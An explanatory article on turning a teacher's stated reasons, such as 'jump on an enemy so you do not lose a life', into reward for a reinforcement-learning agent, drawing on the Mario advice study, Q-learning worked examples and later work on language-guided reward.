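# Turning a teacher's stated reasons into reward for a reinforcement-learning agent

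## Reward, value and the proposal to use reasons

*Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL* (Krening, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) quotes advice from a study in which people explained the video game Mario Bros. aloud to teach a software agent. One example is "Jump on an enemy so you do not lose a life". The agent that the researchers built could follow the advice to jump on an enemy, but it had no way to use the reason. Many participants gave reasons anyway, as if they had to convince the agent, and the researchers suggested that future work "may try to convert reasons for actions into reward information".

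A reinforcement-learning agent receives a number called a reward at each step and learns to collect as much reward as it can. In one sentence of their paper, Krening and colleagues suggest that because losing a life is bad, it should give the agent a negative reward, and the agent should then jump on enemies to avoid that reward. They did not build or test this. They also did not say how large the negative reward should be, how a program would find the bad outcome in the teacher's words, or what should happen when a teacher's reason is wrong.

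The teacher is the person who instructs the agent or judges its behaviour. When the teacher tells the agent to jump on the enemy "so you do not lose a life", the quoted words are the stated reason, jumping on the enemy is the recommended action, and losing a life is the named outcome, which the action supposedly prevents.

Reasons are appealing because they can apply to situations that the advice they come with doesn't cover. "Jump on an enemy" doesn't help at the edge of a hole, but an agent that treats losing a life as bad has grounds to avoid the hole even if its teacher forgot to mention holes. In the Mario study, holes were the leading cause of death, and nobody mentioned them when speaking freely. Whether an agent could learn this way depends on what reward does in the learning process.

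### How an agent learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns what to do by acting and receiving a numerical reward after each action. At each time step, the agent has a state, meaning the information available to it about its situation. The Mario agent's state included the type of each object in view, the object's position relative to Mario, and whether Mario could jump at that moment. The agent picks an action, such as moving right or jumping. The game then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which may be positive, negative or zero. The agent's rule for picking actions, called a policy, assigns to every state an action or a probability for each possible action.

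Researchers usually write this set-up as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the rewards and a discount factor. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The quantity the agent tries to maximise is the expected size of this sum:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

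Krening and colleagues set γ to 0.95. A reward of 10 at the next step then counts as 10, while the same reward ten steps later counts as 10 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 6.

The value of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from that state onwards. The action value, written Q(s, a), is the total it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. An agent with accurate action values would have an easy job, since it would only have to take the action with the highest Q in each state. At the start it has no accurate values, only guesses. Q-learning, the method behind the Mario agent, corrects one guess after each step:

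$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

Here s′ is the new state, and the term with "max" is the agent's current estimate of the value of the best action there. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. Krening and colleagues used 0.1.

Suppose the agent's estimate for jumping right, with a coin just ahead, is 5. Mario jumps and collects the coin for a reward of 10. In the state where he lands, the best available action has an estimated value of 20. The new evidence is 10 + 0.95 × 20 = 29, and the estimate becomes 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 29 = 7.4. If the same thing keeps happening, the estimate approaches 29. Of the 29, 10 is the reward for the coin and 19 comes from the estimated value of what Mario can do next. Because each estimate includes the value of the next state, the states that lead up to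 the coin also gain value on later visits, even though they give no reward themselves.

An agent that always took its current best guess might never discover a better action, so some of its steps have to be random. The Mario agent chose at random on 80 per cent of its steps at first, and this share fell over time to a minimum of 15 per cent. Random play is slow and loses many lives, which is a large part of the reason for wanting a human teacher.

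### What counts, and what leads to it

The proposal depends on the distinction between reward and value. Reward defines the agent's goal, and value measures how much reward a state or action is likely to lead to. For example, a chess program can learn from a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, with nothing for captures. Taking the opponent's queen will still come to have a high value, because positions with an extra queen tend to end in wins. If the programmer also rewards taking the queen, the program may learn to do so even when it loses the game as a result.

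In the Mario sentence, the lost life is a matter of reward, while the jump has value because it prevents that loss. The teacher recommends jumping for this reason and gives no sign of caring about jumps themselves. The proposal is therefore to assign a negative reward to losing a life and let the agent learn that jumping is worthwhile.

The agent that Krening and colleagues did build left the reward unchanged and temporarily overrode the action values instead. In their example, Mario has a coin and an enemy near him. The teacher advises walking right for coins and jumping right for enemies, and warns against moving left for coins and walking right for enemies. The agent enters +2000 for each piece of advice and −2000 for each warning, then adds up the entries for each action. Jumping right totals 2000, walking right 0 and moving left −2000. After the agent has followed a piece of advice a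 set number of times, the program removes the artificial value and the agent relies on what it has learned.

After learning, jumping right still has the highest total, 60, but walking right has dropped to −40 (10 for the coin, −50 for the enemy) and now ranks below moving left, which has a total of −1. Every warning was entered as −2000, so the agent could not tell at first that injuring Mario is much worse than missing a coin, and it learned this from the rewards. Reasons might help to fill this gap, because "so you do not lose a life" at least indicates what is at stake.

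However, reward takes effect later than advice of the +2000 kind, which changes what the agent does the first time it meets an enemy. In plain Q-learning, a negative reward for losing a life changes nothing until the agent has lost one, because the update uses only rewards the agent has already received. Converting the reason into reward would therefore not make the instruction redundant, and a sensible design would probably keep both.

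### The things a teacher can give

A teacher can also help without speaking, by picking up the controller and demonstrating how to play the level, for example by jumping on an enemy. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines demonstrative feedback as a reference for the agent to imitate, and generally assumes that the behaviour is optimal for the reward function the person has in mind. The agent still has to work out that function from the behaviour, and one such jump could come from a player who wants to stay alive, wants points or is in a hurry.

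Approving or disapproving takes the teacher less effort. The teacher watches the agent play and presses a button for "bad" when Mario walks into the enemy. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) calls this evaluative feedback or critique, and uses the same terms when a teacher watches two runs and picks the better one. A program can use the button presses directly as reward. A "bad" press indicates that something about the last few moments was wrong, but the agent has to find out what.

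An instruction can name the action to take, such as "Jump on enemies," or give a warning, such as "Do not fall into chasms." Researchers continued to study instructions after 2017. For example, *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) combines reinforcement learning with spoken commands like "move left". It reports higher cumulative reward and less human frustration than an earlier method, Policy Shaping, given equivalent input.

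Teachers usually give a reason along with a demonstration, a command or feedback. The teacher who says "Jump on an enemy" adds "so you do not lose a life"; the teacher who pressed "bad" might add "because that made you lose a life". The reason identifies which result the teacher had in mind, information that the jump, the button press and the command all lack.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) describes existing systems that turn instructions into reward. These systems learn to match an instruction to a goal state or a stretch of behaviour, then reward the agent for achieving it. This works for "Go to the red hat", because arriving at the hat is the point of the instruction. Applied to the Mario sentence, the same method would reward the agent for jumping on enemies, which is the recommended action but only a means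 to an end. The survey also covers language that informs an agent about its rewards or about how its world behaves, such as "scorpions are fast". Stated reasons fit better in this category, and they tend to mix the two kinds of information. The Mario sentence, for example, makes a claim about what jumping does and presupposes that losing a life is bad.

All these inputs have to be translated into a reward signal before a reinforcement-learning agent can learn from them. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) reviewed 141 papers on human feedback and made this translation a central part of their framework. They also argue that a choice between two outputs, the most common input in current practice, is a very limited way for people to express what they want.

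Part of the translation has become much easier since 2017. *A Signal Contract for Online Language Grounding and Discovery in Decision-Making* (2025) cites Text2Reward and Eureka, which use a large language model to write reward code from a task description, and notes that models trained on images and text can score an agent's behaviour against a written prompt. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, distinguishes language that sets up the task before any policy runs from verbal feedback that training turns into lasting changes in the policy. A reason converted into reward would partly fit both categories, because it changes what counts as success and arrives as a comment on how to play. The newer tools make it far more plausible that a program could read the teacher's sentence and write a penalty for lost lives, but someone or something still has to choose the size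 of the penalty, and the code still has to detect the right event.

The 2017 proposal also leaves open what happens to the environment reward, which is the reward the task already gives. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) separates methods that add a signal to this reward from methods that replace it. Adding is the natural reading for Mario, because a teacher who wants him to stay alive presumably still wants him to finish the level, and a reward based only on the teacher's reason would give the agent no incentive to move.

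### A small game

The full Mario game has far too many states for calculations by hand. A much smaller one keeps the parts that matter.

Mario must get past an enemy to reach a flag. When he meets the enemy, he can jump on it, walk into it, or stand still. Jumping kills him with probability p_jump and otherwise removes the enemy, leaving the way to the flag clear. Walking kills him with a higher probability, p_walk, and otherwise gets him past the enemy. Standing still changes nothing, and there is no time limit. Mario has one life, so the game ends when he dies or reaches the flag.

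Reaching the flag gives a reward of 10. The environment gives no other reward, positive or negative, for jumping, removing the enemy or losing the life, so any number attached to the lost life must come from the teacher's words. Unless a calculation gives a different figure, the discount factor is 1, so the flag is worth 10 however long Mario takes to reach it.

Getting from the teacher's sentence to a number in this game takes seven steps:

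1. Collect the reason together with the advice.
2. Separate the claims in it.
3. Recognise the named outcome when it occurs in play.
4. Set the sign and size of the reward.
5. Attach the reward to the right event.
6. Learn from many reasons at once.
7. Check the result against what the teacher meant.

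## Collecting reasons: what people said in the Mario study

In the Mario study, Krening and colleagues had five people explain the game in three different ways, so their results also show how much the form of the question affects the answer.

Each participant first played until they were comfortable, including at least one level at each of difficulties 0, 1 and 2. For the free-form explanation, the researcher then said "Imagine I know nothing about how to play Mario", asked the participant to explain, and let them talk until they had finished. For the structured explanation, the participant had to name the objects in the game from memory and give one action for each, if possible in the form "When Mario encounters an object, he should do this action." The third explanation was a fill-in-the-blank survey with pictures of the objects and a list of actions to choose from.

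None of the three prompts asked for reasons, so participants volunteered every reason they gave. They could not give reasons in the survey, because each answer was an action from the list.

### What people left out and what they added

Nobody gave a number for distance, speed or position. People said to jump on the enemy but didn't say when. Almost nobody explained how to deal with steps, presumably because they seemed too easy to mention.

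Nobody mentioned the holes when speaking freely, but three participants gave advice about them in the structured explanation, and all five did in the survey. So a teacher's silence about an outcome is weak evidence that the teacher doesn't care about it.

The participants also said a lot that nobody had asked for. Some described what things look like ("You are a guy in red clothes") or explained what each key does. Others gave sequences of actions, such as speeding up, then jumping over a hole. Several explained how to reach secret levels through tunnels, which was impossible in this version of the game, so they must have been drawing on other Mario games. The person with the least gaming experience gave the most detail and often added which key to press. This led to an error where the spoken advice was right but the key was wrong.

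Participants also gave reasons without being asked. The study's "many participants" who did this were at most five people. Their reasons were mixed with other unrequested material, so a program that collects reasons from free speech has to pick them out from descriptions, definitions and tips for a different game.

### How the prompt changed the answers

The structured prompt produced more sentences that the agent could use, 27 compared with 19 from the free-form explanations, but the advice was worse. Almost every piece of it was "jump", whereas in the free-form explanations people had told Mario to collect things, jump over them, hit them from below or throw fireballs. An agent that only jumps straight up makes no progress and will eventually lose the level.

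Krening and colleagues blame mental effort: the participants had to remember the objects, think of good advice and fit it into a set sentence, all while speaking. The survey supports this, because its pictures and lists removed most of that work and the answers became varied again. However, everyone took the survey last, after explaining the game twice. In the structured format, participants also had to give a single action, which encourages one-word answers, so someone who said "jump" for a hole may well have meant "jump over it".

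The safest lesson for collecting reasons is to avoid adding work to a question that people already find hard. Adding "and say why" to the structured prompt would give the speaker one more thing to put into words. A short "why?" after each survey answer seems more promising, because the teacher has already chosen the object and the action by then, but the Mario study didn't try this.

### From a sentence to a temporary value

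The agent used object-focused advice, which Krening, Harrison and colleagues had introduced the year before in a short paper, *Object-Focused Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Each piece of advice links one action to one type of object, such as "jump right" to enemies. The teacher doesn't have to say where the enemy should be.

The agent keeps a separate table of action values for each type of object, so advice about coins puts the temporary +2000 or −2000 in the coin table. It counts how often it has followed the advice in each situation and removes the temporary value separately for each one. In the researchers' example, it jumps the first 25 times it sees a coin to the northeast and the first 25 times it sees one to the southwest. Throughout, it updates its ordinary action values from the rewards it receives.

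The agent learns when a teacher's advice applies. For example, one teacher advised jumping quickly to the right for Goombas, a common walking enemy. The agent learned that this worked when the Goomba was to the right at a medium distance, but that jumping was a mistake when the Goomba was directly overhead, because Mario hit his head on it.

The method stores only an object, an action and a sign, so it records "Jump on an enemy so you do not lose a life" as an enemy, a jump and +2000, and leaves out the part about losing a life.

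### How reasons confused the sorting

Krening and colleagues used sentiment analysis to decide whether a sentence was advice or a warning. Their software, developed at Stanford and trained on film reviews, classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative in tone. The agent would treat positive and neutral sentences as advice and negative ones as warnings.

This works for "It would be bad to walk right into an enemy." It fails when a teacher recommends an action to prevent something bad, as teachers often do. One participant said "If you see a shell shooting at you, jump to avoid it", and the software classified the sentence as negative. An agent that took this as a warning would avoid jumping near shells. The game's vocabulary caused similar errors. The software also classified "There are holes in the ground you should jump over" as negative, and words like "enemy", "killing" and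 "fireball" rarely appear in positive film reviews.

The researchers then added a second step for negative sentences. The program split each sentence into clauses and classified each one separately. If at least half of the clauses were positive or neutral, the sentence counted as advice after all.

| | Free-form | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences classed as positive or neutral that were classed correctly | 86% | 95% |
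| Sentences classed as negative that were real warnings | 47% | 16% |
| Overall accuracy before splitting | 56% | 50% |
| Overall accuracy after splitting | 83% | 86% |

The structured explanations contained only 4 real warnings in 44 sentences, yet the software classified more than half of the sentences as negative. The free-form figures are slightly inconsistent. About half of those sentences came out positive or neutral and half negative, so accuracies of 86 and 47 per cent should give an overall accuracy of about 66 per cent, not 56. The improvement is large enough that this discrepancy doesn't cancel it, but the exact percentages may be unreliable.

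Splitting the sentence about the shell into clauses helped because the program rated "If you see a shell shooting at you" as neutral. That one clause was enough to turn the sentence into advice, even though the program still rated "jump to avoid it", which contains the recommended action and the reason for it, as negative.

The same rule could also turn a warning into advice. Suppose a teacher says "Do not walk into the enemy, so you can keep playing." If the first clause is negative and the second positive, the rule treats the whole sentence as advice, and the agent walks towards the enemy. Krening and colleagues argue that such mistakes aren't disastrous, because the agent eventually relies on experience and may even benefit from learning early what not to do. That is probably right in a game where losing a life matters little.

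They also considered retraining the software on game language, so that it would learn that killing an enemy isn't bad in Mario. They were reluctant because people may end up adapting their speech to a program that understands only one game's language. They also point out that everyday associations are informative, since "the monster is chasing me" is negative in a way that "the boy is chasing me" isn't.

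The negative tone of a reason is useful for converting it into reward. "So you do not lose a life" sounds negative because losing a life is bad, which is what the agent needs to learn. The filter wrongly attached the negative tone to the action. A program that attached it to the outcome named in the reason could have used the same words to support a negative reward for losing a life.

### What the agents learned

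For the learning test, Krening and colleagues trained one agent per participant on the survey answers, in which the objects and actions were already identified. The agents never had to learn from a spoken explanation, so the results are about the value of telling an agent what to do.

After 400 rounds of learning, the agent with the best advice fell into about 16 per cent of the holes it encountered, compared with 34 per cent for an agent without advice. Holes remained difficult partly because the agent's state didn't include Mario's speed. A jump that clears a hole at a run can fail at a walk, and the agent couldn't distinguish the two situations. In an example based on one participant's advice about coins, an agent that received both advice and warnings collected about twice as much reward as one with advice alone. The 2016 paper gives the same percentages for holes, apparently from the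 same experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication.

One of the researchers also wrote deliberately harmful advice, such as standing still while an enemy approaches. The agent recovered quickly and ended up falling into holes as often as the agent without advice. Mediocre advice could be harder to overcome. When a coin was to the northeast, harmful advice soon produced negative action values, so almost any other action looked better. Mediocre advice earned some reward and its action values stayed positive, so fewer alternatives could beat it. The agent's random exploration also seldom tried the same alternative several times in a row, so it was slow to find a better one.

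This recovery depended on an environment reward that the teacher couldn't change. The agent tried the bad advice, received low rewards and stopped following it. If the teacher's words had set the reward, a mistake in them would have changed the standard for judging the agent's actions. Reasons converted into reward therefore need safeguards that temporary advice doesn't.

The small number of teachers limits the study in other ways. The researchers labelled advice good, mediocre or bad after seeing how much reward it led to, so the 16 per cent comes from the most successful of five teachers and is weak evidence about a typical teacher. They averaged results over 100 rounds, which reduces the effect of luck in the game but not of differences between people. Five teachers are also too few to show how often teachers give reasons, whether experienced players give better ones, or how often those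 reasons are true.

### A follow-up with four words

The follow-up study, *Newtonian Action Advice*, narrowed what teachers could say to "up", "down", "left" and "right". In it, 24 people taught an agent to rescue an injured person after a radiation leak. The agent kept moving in the given direction for a set number of steps, then went back to choosing for itself. It also remembered the command for the next time it reached the same place, until the teacher gave a new one.

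None of the participants were experts in machine learning; they included a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran. Each also trained a Policy Shaping agent, which learned from spoken praise and criticism. They found the agent that followed commands less frustrating and more intelligent than the Policy Shaping agent, and clearer in how it used what they said. People evidently like an agent that does what it is told straight away, which is another argument for keeping the instruction when a teacher gives a reason with it.

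Participants could not explain themselves through the commands, but they could to some extent through criticism. *Newtonian Action Advice* gives the example "You're wasting time", which describes an outcome the teacher dislikes. The program again used sentiment analysis and kept only the fact that the comment was negative.

A simulation in the same study shows where a reason could have helped. The shortest route took 10 steps, passed next to the radiation and earned a total reward of 102. A safer route took 12 steps and earned 100. Because the reward set by the researchers favoured the shorter route, a teacher who preferred the safer one had to override the agent with four commands. A reason such as "Go round, so you stay away from the radiation" would have shown what to change in the reward. With a penalty of more than 2 for passing beside the radiation, the safer route would earn more,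 and the agent could then have found it without the commands.

### What people write for the next player

A much larger study, *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025), gives a better idea of what people put into advice about a game. In it, 120 people played simple video games and then wrote advice for someone who had never played them. The games showed only coloured squares, and players had to find out for themselves which squares were dangerous and how to win.

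The researchers found information about how the game works in 88 per cent of the messages, ways of losing in 74 per cent and ways of winning in 64 per cent. This is encouraging for the 2017 proposal, since ways of losing are outcomes that could receive a negative reward. However, the games needed more explanation than Mario does, which may have made people more thorough. The figures also don't show how often someone linked an action to an outcome, as a reason does. For example, "Yellow kills you" counts as information about losing even when the writer recommends nothing.

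Colas and colleagues also built an agent that learned from these messages. It considers many possible sets of rules for the game, including what kills the player and what earns reward. For each set, a language model estimates how likely a person who believed those rules would be to write the message. Someone who thinks yellow is deadly is more likely to write "Avoid yellow at all cost", so that message raises the probability of rules in which yellow is deadly. The agent combines this with what it sees in play. With human advice, the median number of attempts needed fell from 2.5 to 1.25 for the agent and from 4 to 2.25 for human players.

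The agent learned more from messages written by another copy of the model than from messages written by people. This was true even when the model based its messages on games that people had played, so the difference was probably due to how the messages were written rather than what the writers knew. People included strategies ("take time to look for safe patterns"), comparisons ("orange is like terminator") and feelings, which other people could use but the agent had difficulty interpreting. About 11 per cent of the human messages contained errors, which would be a more serious problem if the messages determined the reward.

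### Separating the action from its purpose

Language models are now the obvious tool for reading a teacher's sentence, in place of the film-review software. A program needs to identify the recommended action, the outcome the teacher named and the relation between them. Linguists study a version of this task called discourse relation classification, in which a program labels the relation between two pieces of text. One common scheme has 17 labels, including purpose, cause, condition and explanation.

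Splitting text into clauses is easier than naming the relation between them. Li and Carenini (2025), in *BeDiscovER*, note that researchers widely regard the splitting as nearly solved, at about 90 per cent on F1, a measure that combines missed and false boundaries. They tested how well general language models name the relation without special training. The best, GPT-5-mini set to reason at length, scored between 36 and 57 per cent, depending on the linguistic framework behind the data.

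Training on the task helps a great deal. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task*, trained a much smaller model on labelled examples, and it averaged 71 per cent across 38 datasets in 16 languages. In Li and Carenini's comparison by framework, this system scored between 65 and 83 per cent.

These scores cover all 17 relations, so they don't measure how well a model handles purpose clauses alone. They may also understate how well a model would do on a sentence like the Mario one. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Some of its errors probably come from unfamiliar labels rather than from misunderstanding the text. Li and Carenini suspect this for the framework with the lowest scores, which is fairly new. Many of the test items also lack a connecting word, whereas the Mario sentence contains "so". Both papers find that clear connecting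 words make the relation easier to identify, and the trained system reached 97 per cent on a Thai dataset full of them.

Connecting words can still mislead. *DiscoTrack* (2025) points out that "because" can mark a cause or an explanation. "You died because you walked into the enemy" tells the agent what caused the death, while "Jump, because enemies are dangerous" explains why the teacher recommends jumping. "Otherwise" also has several uses, and a teacher could say "Jump, otherwise you will lose a life." When Li and Carenini asked GPT-5-mini to identify the use of "otherwise" in a sentence, it was right 35.5 per cent of the time. With a definition of each use it reached 43.9 per cent, and with an example as well, 71.8 per cent. Definitions and examples are therefore probably worth including in a prompt for extracting reasons, although the extra text made the smallest model in the test perform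 worse.

The program also has to identify which clause describes the action and which the purpose. Ju and colleagues gave their system the direction of each relation, which human annotators had supplied in advance. This was the system's most useful extra information, and without it accuracy fell by more than 4 per cent on 32 of the 38 datasets. A program learning from a teacher's reasons would have to infer the direction itself, and a mistake could lead it to treat losing a life as the recommended action.

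Of these datasets, the conversations from the game Minecraft are the closest to a person teaching an agent. The system trained by Ju and colleagues identified 90 per cent of the relations in them correctly when given the two pieces of text to compare. Li and Carenini gave GPT-5-mini a harder task, in which it also had to find which remarks were connected. It scored 66 per cent on finding the connections and 32 per cent when it also had to name the relation. A model trained on such conversations scored 88 and 80 per cent on the same two tasks. Some training on players' actual speech therefore looks worthwhile for a program that has to read many of their reasons.

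Even a correct label doesn't show whether an action is meant to bring about an outcome or prevent it. "Jump so you get the coin" and "Jump so you do not lose a life" both express a purpose, but the second describes an outcome to avoid. The program therefore has to record the word "not" separately, because if it rewarded whatever appeared in the purpose clause, it would reward the agent for losing lives.

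## What a reason claims, and what the agent already values

After a program has found the action and the purpose in "Jump on an enemy so you do not lose a life", it still has to separate the causal claim, that jumping makes losing a life less likely, from the value claim, that losing a life is bad. The teacher asserts the first and takes the second for granted. The two claims concern different parts of the Markov decision process, and an agent may need one, both or neither.

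Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, write P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) for the reward on that step. Let O stand for the states in which Mario has just lost a life, and P(O | s, a) for the probability of landing in one of them. The causal claim is then:

$$P(O \mid s, \text{jump}) < P(O \mid s, \text{alternative})$$

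The simplest way to write the value claim is as a cost c inside the reward:

$$R(s,a,s') = R_{\text{other}}(s,a,s') - c \cdot [s' \in O], \qquad c > 0$$

The square bracket equals 1 if Mario has just lost a life and 0 otherwise, and R_other covers everything else that matters in the game.

The causal claim depends on which alternative jumping is compared with, and the teacher didn't name one. Even in the small game, jumping kills Mario less often than walking into the enemy does, but more often than standing still, which never kills him. The teacher presumably imagines a player heading for the flag, so the alternative is walking. A program that compared jumping with standing still would mark the teacher's claim as false. The danger may also come several steps after the action, and then the probability depends on what Mario does in between.

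The value claim is ambiguous too. A teacher may think that losing a life is bad in itself, or bad only because a dead Mario can't reach the flag. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) borrow a distinction from philosophy between asking why it is right to donate to a medical charity and asking why people dying is a reason to donate. "People are dying" answers the first question but is compatible with very different answers to the second, such as bad consequences or a failure to respect human dignity. Similarly, the Mario teacher explains why to jump but doesn't say why losing a life is bad.

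People who play Mario already want to keep their lives, so they learn mostly the causal claim from the sentence. For a reinforcement-learning agent, a lost life matters only if it reduces the reward the agent can collect. Teachers who speak to the agent as they would to a person may therefore fail to tell it that losing a life is bad, or may repeat something its reward already covers.

### Four cases

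The reward accounts for a lost life if the agent can expect to collect less after losing one, even without an explicit penalty. What the teacher's sentence adds depends on whether the reward does this and on whether the agent has already learned that jumping saves lives.

| | The agent has learned that jumping saves lives | The agent has not learned this |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward already covers lost lives** | The reason adds nothing, and no new reward is necessary. | The reason adds the causal claim. It can guide learning without new reward. |
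| **Reward does not cover lost lives** | The reason adds the value claim, which calls for new reward. | The reason adds both claims. It calls for new reward, and the agent also needs guidance on how to act. |

Suppose an agent is new to a game where death already carries a large penalty. It has the right goal but hasn't learned what to do about enemies. A larger penalty would make its first deaths lose it more reward, but wouldn't indicate that it should try jumping.

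An agent that has met thousands of enemies in a game whose reward ignores lives may have learned that walking into them kills Mario and still do it whenever it is quicker. A penalty for dying adds what the reward lacks, but how quickly the agent changes depends on how it stores what it has learned. A model-based agent keeps separate estimates of P and R, so a program can change R and work out new action values without further play. The Mario agent that Krening and colleagues built is model-free and stores only action values, which combine the effects of P and R. A change in reward leaves these values out of date, and the agent has to lose more lives to correct them. Even an experienced model-free agent could therefore benefit from the instruction to jump.

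A designer can check which case applies before adding anything. To see whether the reward already accounts for lost lives, the designer can compare the agent's value estimate just after losing a life with its estimate for the same position with the life intact. To test the causal claim, the designer can count how often a death follows each action. Early in training the agent's estimates are mostly guesses, so it is better to work out the values from the rules of the game where possible.

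### The same sentence in two games

Suppose Mario survives 90 per cent of jumps onto the enemy in the small game and 20 per cent of walks into it. Reaching the flag is worth 10, and death ends the game. Jumping is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, walking is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, and standing still is worth 0. The reward contains no penalty for dying, but an agent that learns these values will jump, because Mario can't reach the flag once he is dead.

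Suppose we now add a penalty of 5 for losing a life. The 5 is only an example, and how large the penalty should be is a separate question. Jumping falls to 9 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 and walking to 2 − 0.8 × 5 = −2. The gap between them widens, but jumping was already best.

The result is different if Mario can restart in front of the same enemy any number of times after dying. Without discounting, he will eventually get past the enemy and collect 10 whether he always walks or always jumps, so the environment reward doesn't favor either action.

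If Mario survives each attempt with probability p, he dies (1 − p)/p times on average before he succeeds. This is 4 deaths if he always walks and about 0.11 if he always jumps. With a penalty of 5 per death, always walking is worth 10 − 4 × 5 = −10 and always jumping is worth about 9.4. Walking once and jumping from then on is worth about 5.6, so Mario should jump from the start.

| | Always jump | Always walk |
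|---|---|---|
| Death ends the game, no penalty | 9 | 2 |
| Death ends the game, penalty of 5 | 8.5 | −2 |
| Mario restarts, no penalty | 10 | 10 |
| Mario restarts, penalty of 5 | about 9.4 | −10 |

The teacher could say the same true sentence in both games, but the penalty changes what is best only in the restart game. A program given only the sentence can't determine whether to add reward.

Many games fall between these two, because a death wastes time. Suppose that each attempt in the restart game takes one step and the discount factor is 0.95, as in the Mario study. Without a penalty, always jumping is worth about 9.9 and always walking about 8.3. The agent now mildly prefers jumping, because deaths delay reaching the flag. New reward is still appropriate if the teacher minds a lost life more than the delay it causes.

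### Double counting

In the game that ends when Mario dies, dying already loses him the chance to earn 10 for reaching the flag. A penalty of 5 raises the loss to 15. If the teacher objected to dying only because it keeps Mario from the flag, the program has counted part of that loss twice.

This does no harm while Mario can jump. But suppose a low ceiling prevents jumping, so he must either walk into the enemy or stand still. Without the penalty, walking is worth 2 and standing still is worth 0, so he should take the risk. With the penalty, walking is worth −2, so he stands still forever. A teacher who cares only about the flag would call this a mistake, because Mario misses the flag if he never moves, just as he does if he dies.

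Another teacher might object to the death itself and prefer Mario to stay where he is. For that teacher, the extra 5 is a penalty that the environment reward left out, so it doesn't count anything twice. Both teachers could use the sentence about jumping on an enemy, so a program would need another question or other evidence to distinguish them.

The original proposal may have run this risk. In Krening and colleagues' coin-and-enemy example, the −50 for walking into the enemy is only illustrative, but it suggests that the reward already penalised injury. Their agent adds up values across objects, so a program that entered the penalty for one death under every object in view would also count it several times.

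Repetition causes a similar problem. A teacher might mention losing a life when talking about enemies, holes and shells. These are three causal claims about one outcome, and a program that added a penalty for each sentence would count losing a life three times as heavily just because the teacher listed three causes.

### Using the causal claim without new reward

When the reward already accounts for lost lives but the agent doesn't know how to avoid losing them, the program can use the reason to change how the agent learns. The Mario study does this with temporary values that make the agent try the recommended action first. Krening and colleagues describe the method as human-directed exploration. The agent also continues to explore at random, so it keeps the long-run learning properties of an agent without advice.

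If the agent also had the reason for the advice, it could watch for the outcome the reason names. It might count lives lost after jumping and after walking, and drop the advice early if jumping was just as deadly. Krening and colleagues didn't test this, but it would use the causal claim directly without changing the reward.

A reason can also affect which features of a situation an agent learns to recognise. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained agents to predict explanations as an extra task. The agent's neural network had the usual outputs for choosing actions and estimating value, plus one that produced a sentence. Training corrected the network when this sentence differed from the right explanation. The explanations did not change the reward or the available actions. Learning to predict them could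 help the agent choose actions because both tasks used the same internal features.

The agents had to pick the odd one out from four objects. For example, one might be the only green object while shapes and textures came in matching pairs, so an agent had to compare all four. Before the agent chose, a program described the relevant properties of the object in front of it. Afterwards, the program explained which features made the choice right or wrong. Agents that learned to predict these explanations solved over 90 per cent of the tasks. Agents trained without explanations stayed near chance in the three-dimensional version. Explanations taken at random from other situations didn't help, and neither did giving agents the right explanations as input.

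In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues made the correct object unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn the reward by choosing on any one of these features. They then tested the agents with one object unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour, the easiest feature to learn. Agents whose explanations had mentioned only one feature chose by that feature more than 85 per cent of the time, although the reward had never favoured that feature over the others.

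This complicates the division between causal and value claims. When a reward is consistent with more than one goal, an explanation can determine which one the agent pursues. A teacher's reason might therefore change the agent's goal in practice without changing its reward, and checking the reward alone would not reveal the change.

The method also needs far more explanation than a Mario teacher would give. The agents began with no knowledge of language and learned from many repetitions of similar program-generated sentences. An earlier study by Tulli and others found no benefit from explanations in a simple symbolic task. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that those explanations had too little to do with the task's structure.

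Pointing takes less interpretation than language. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Guan, Verma and colleagues (2021) combined "good" and "bad" judgements of an agent's actions with boxes around the parts of the screen that mattered. Their program makes copies of the picture with everything outside the boxes blurred. It then trains the agent to assign the same action values to the original and the copies, and applies the teacher's judgement to both. This discourages the agent from basing its choices on irrelevant parts of the screen.

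With simulated teachers, the method learned near-optimal play in Pong and a simple taxi game with about 35 per cent fewer samples. In the driving game Enduro, it consistently scored over 60 after 80,000 samples, compared with 120,000 for an earlier method. In Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than the judgements alone. Guan and colleagues also ran a small test in Enduro with human teachers, who taught for at most 30 minutes per run. The agent learned better with the boxes, even though the teachers gave fewer judgements on average (2,026, compared with 2,405 without boxes). The boxes took little extra time, partly because software detected and tracked the objects.

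Boxes give the agent much less information than a reason does. A teacher would box the enemy whether the reason for jumping was to stay alive or to score points. The teacher also can't box a death that hasn't happened yet, because it isn't on the screen.

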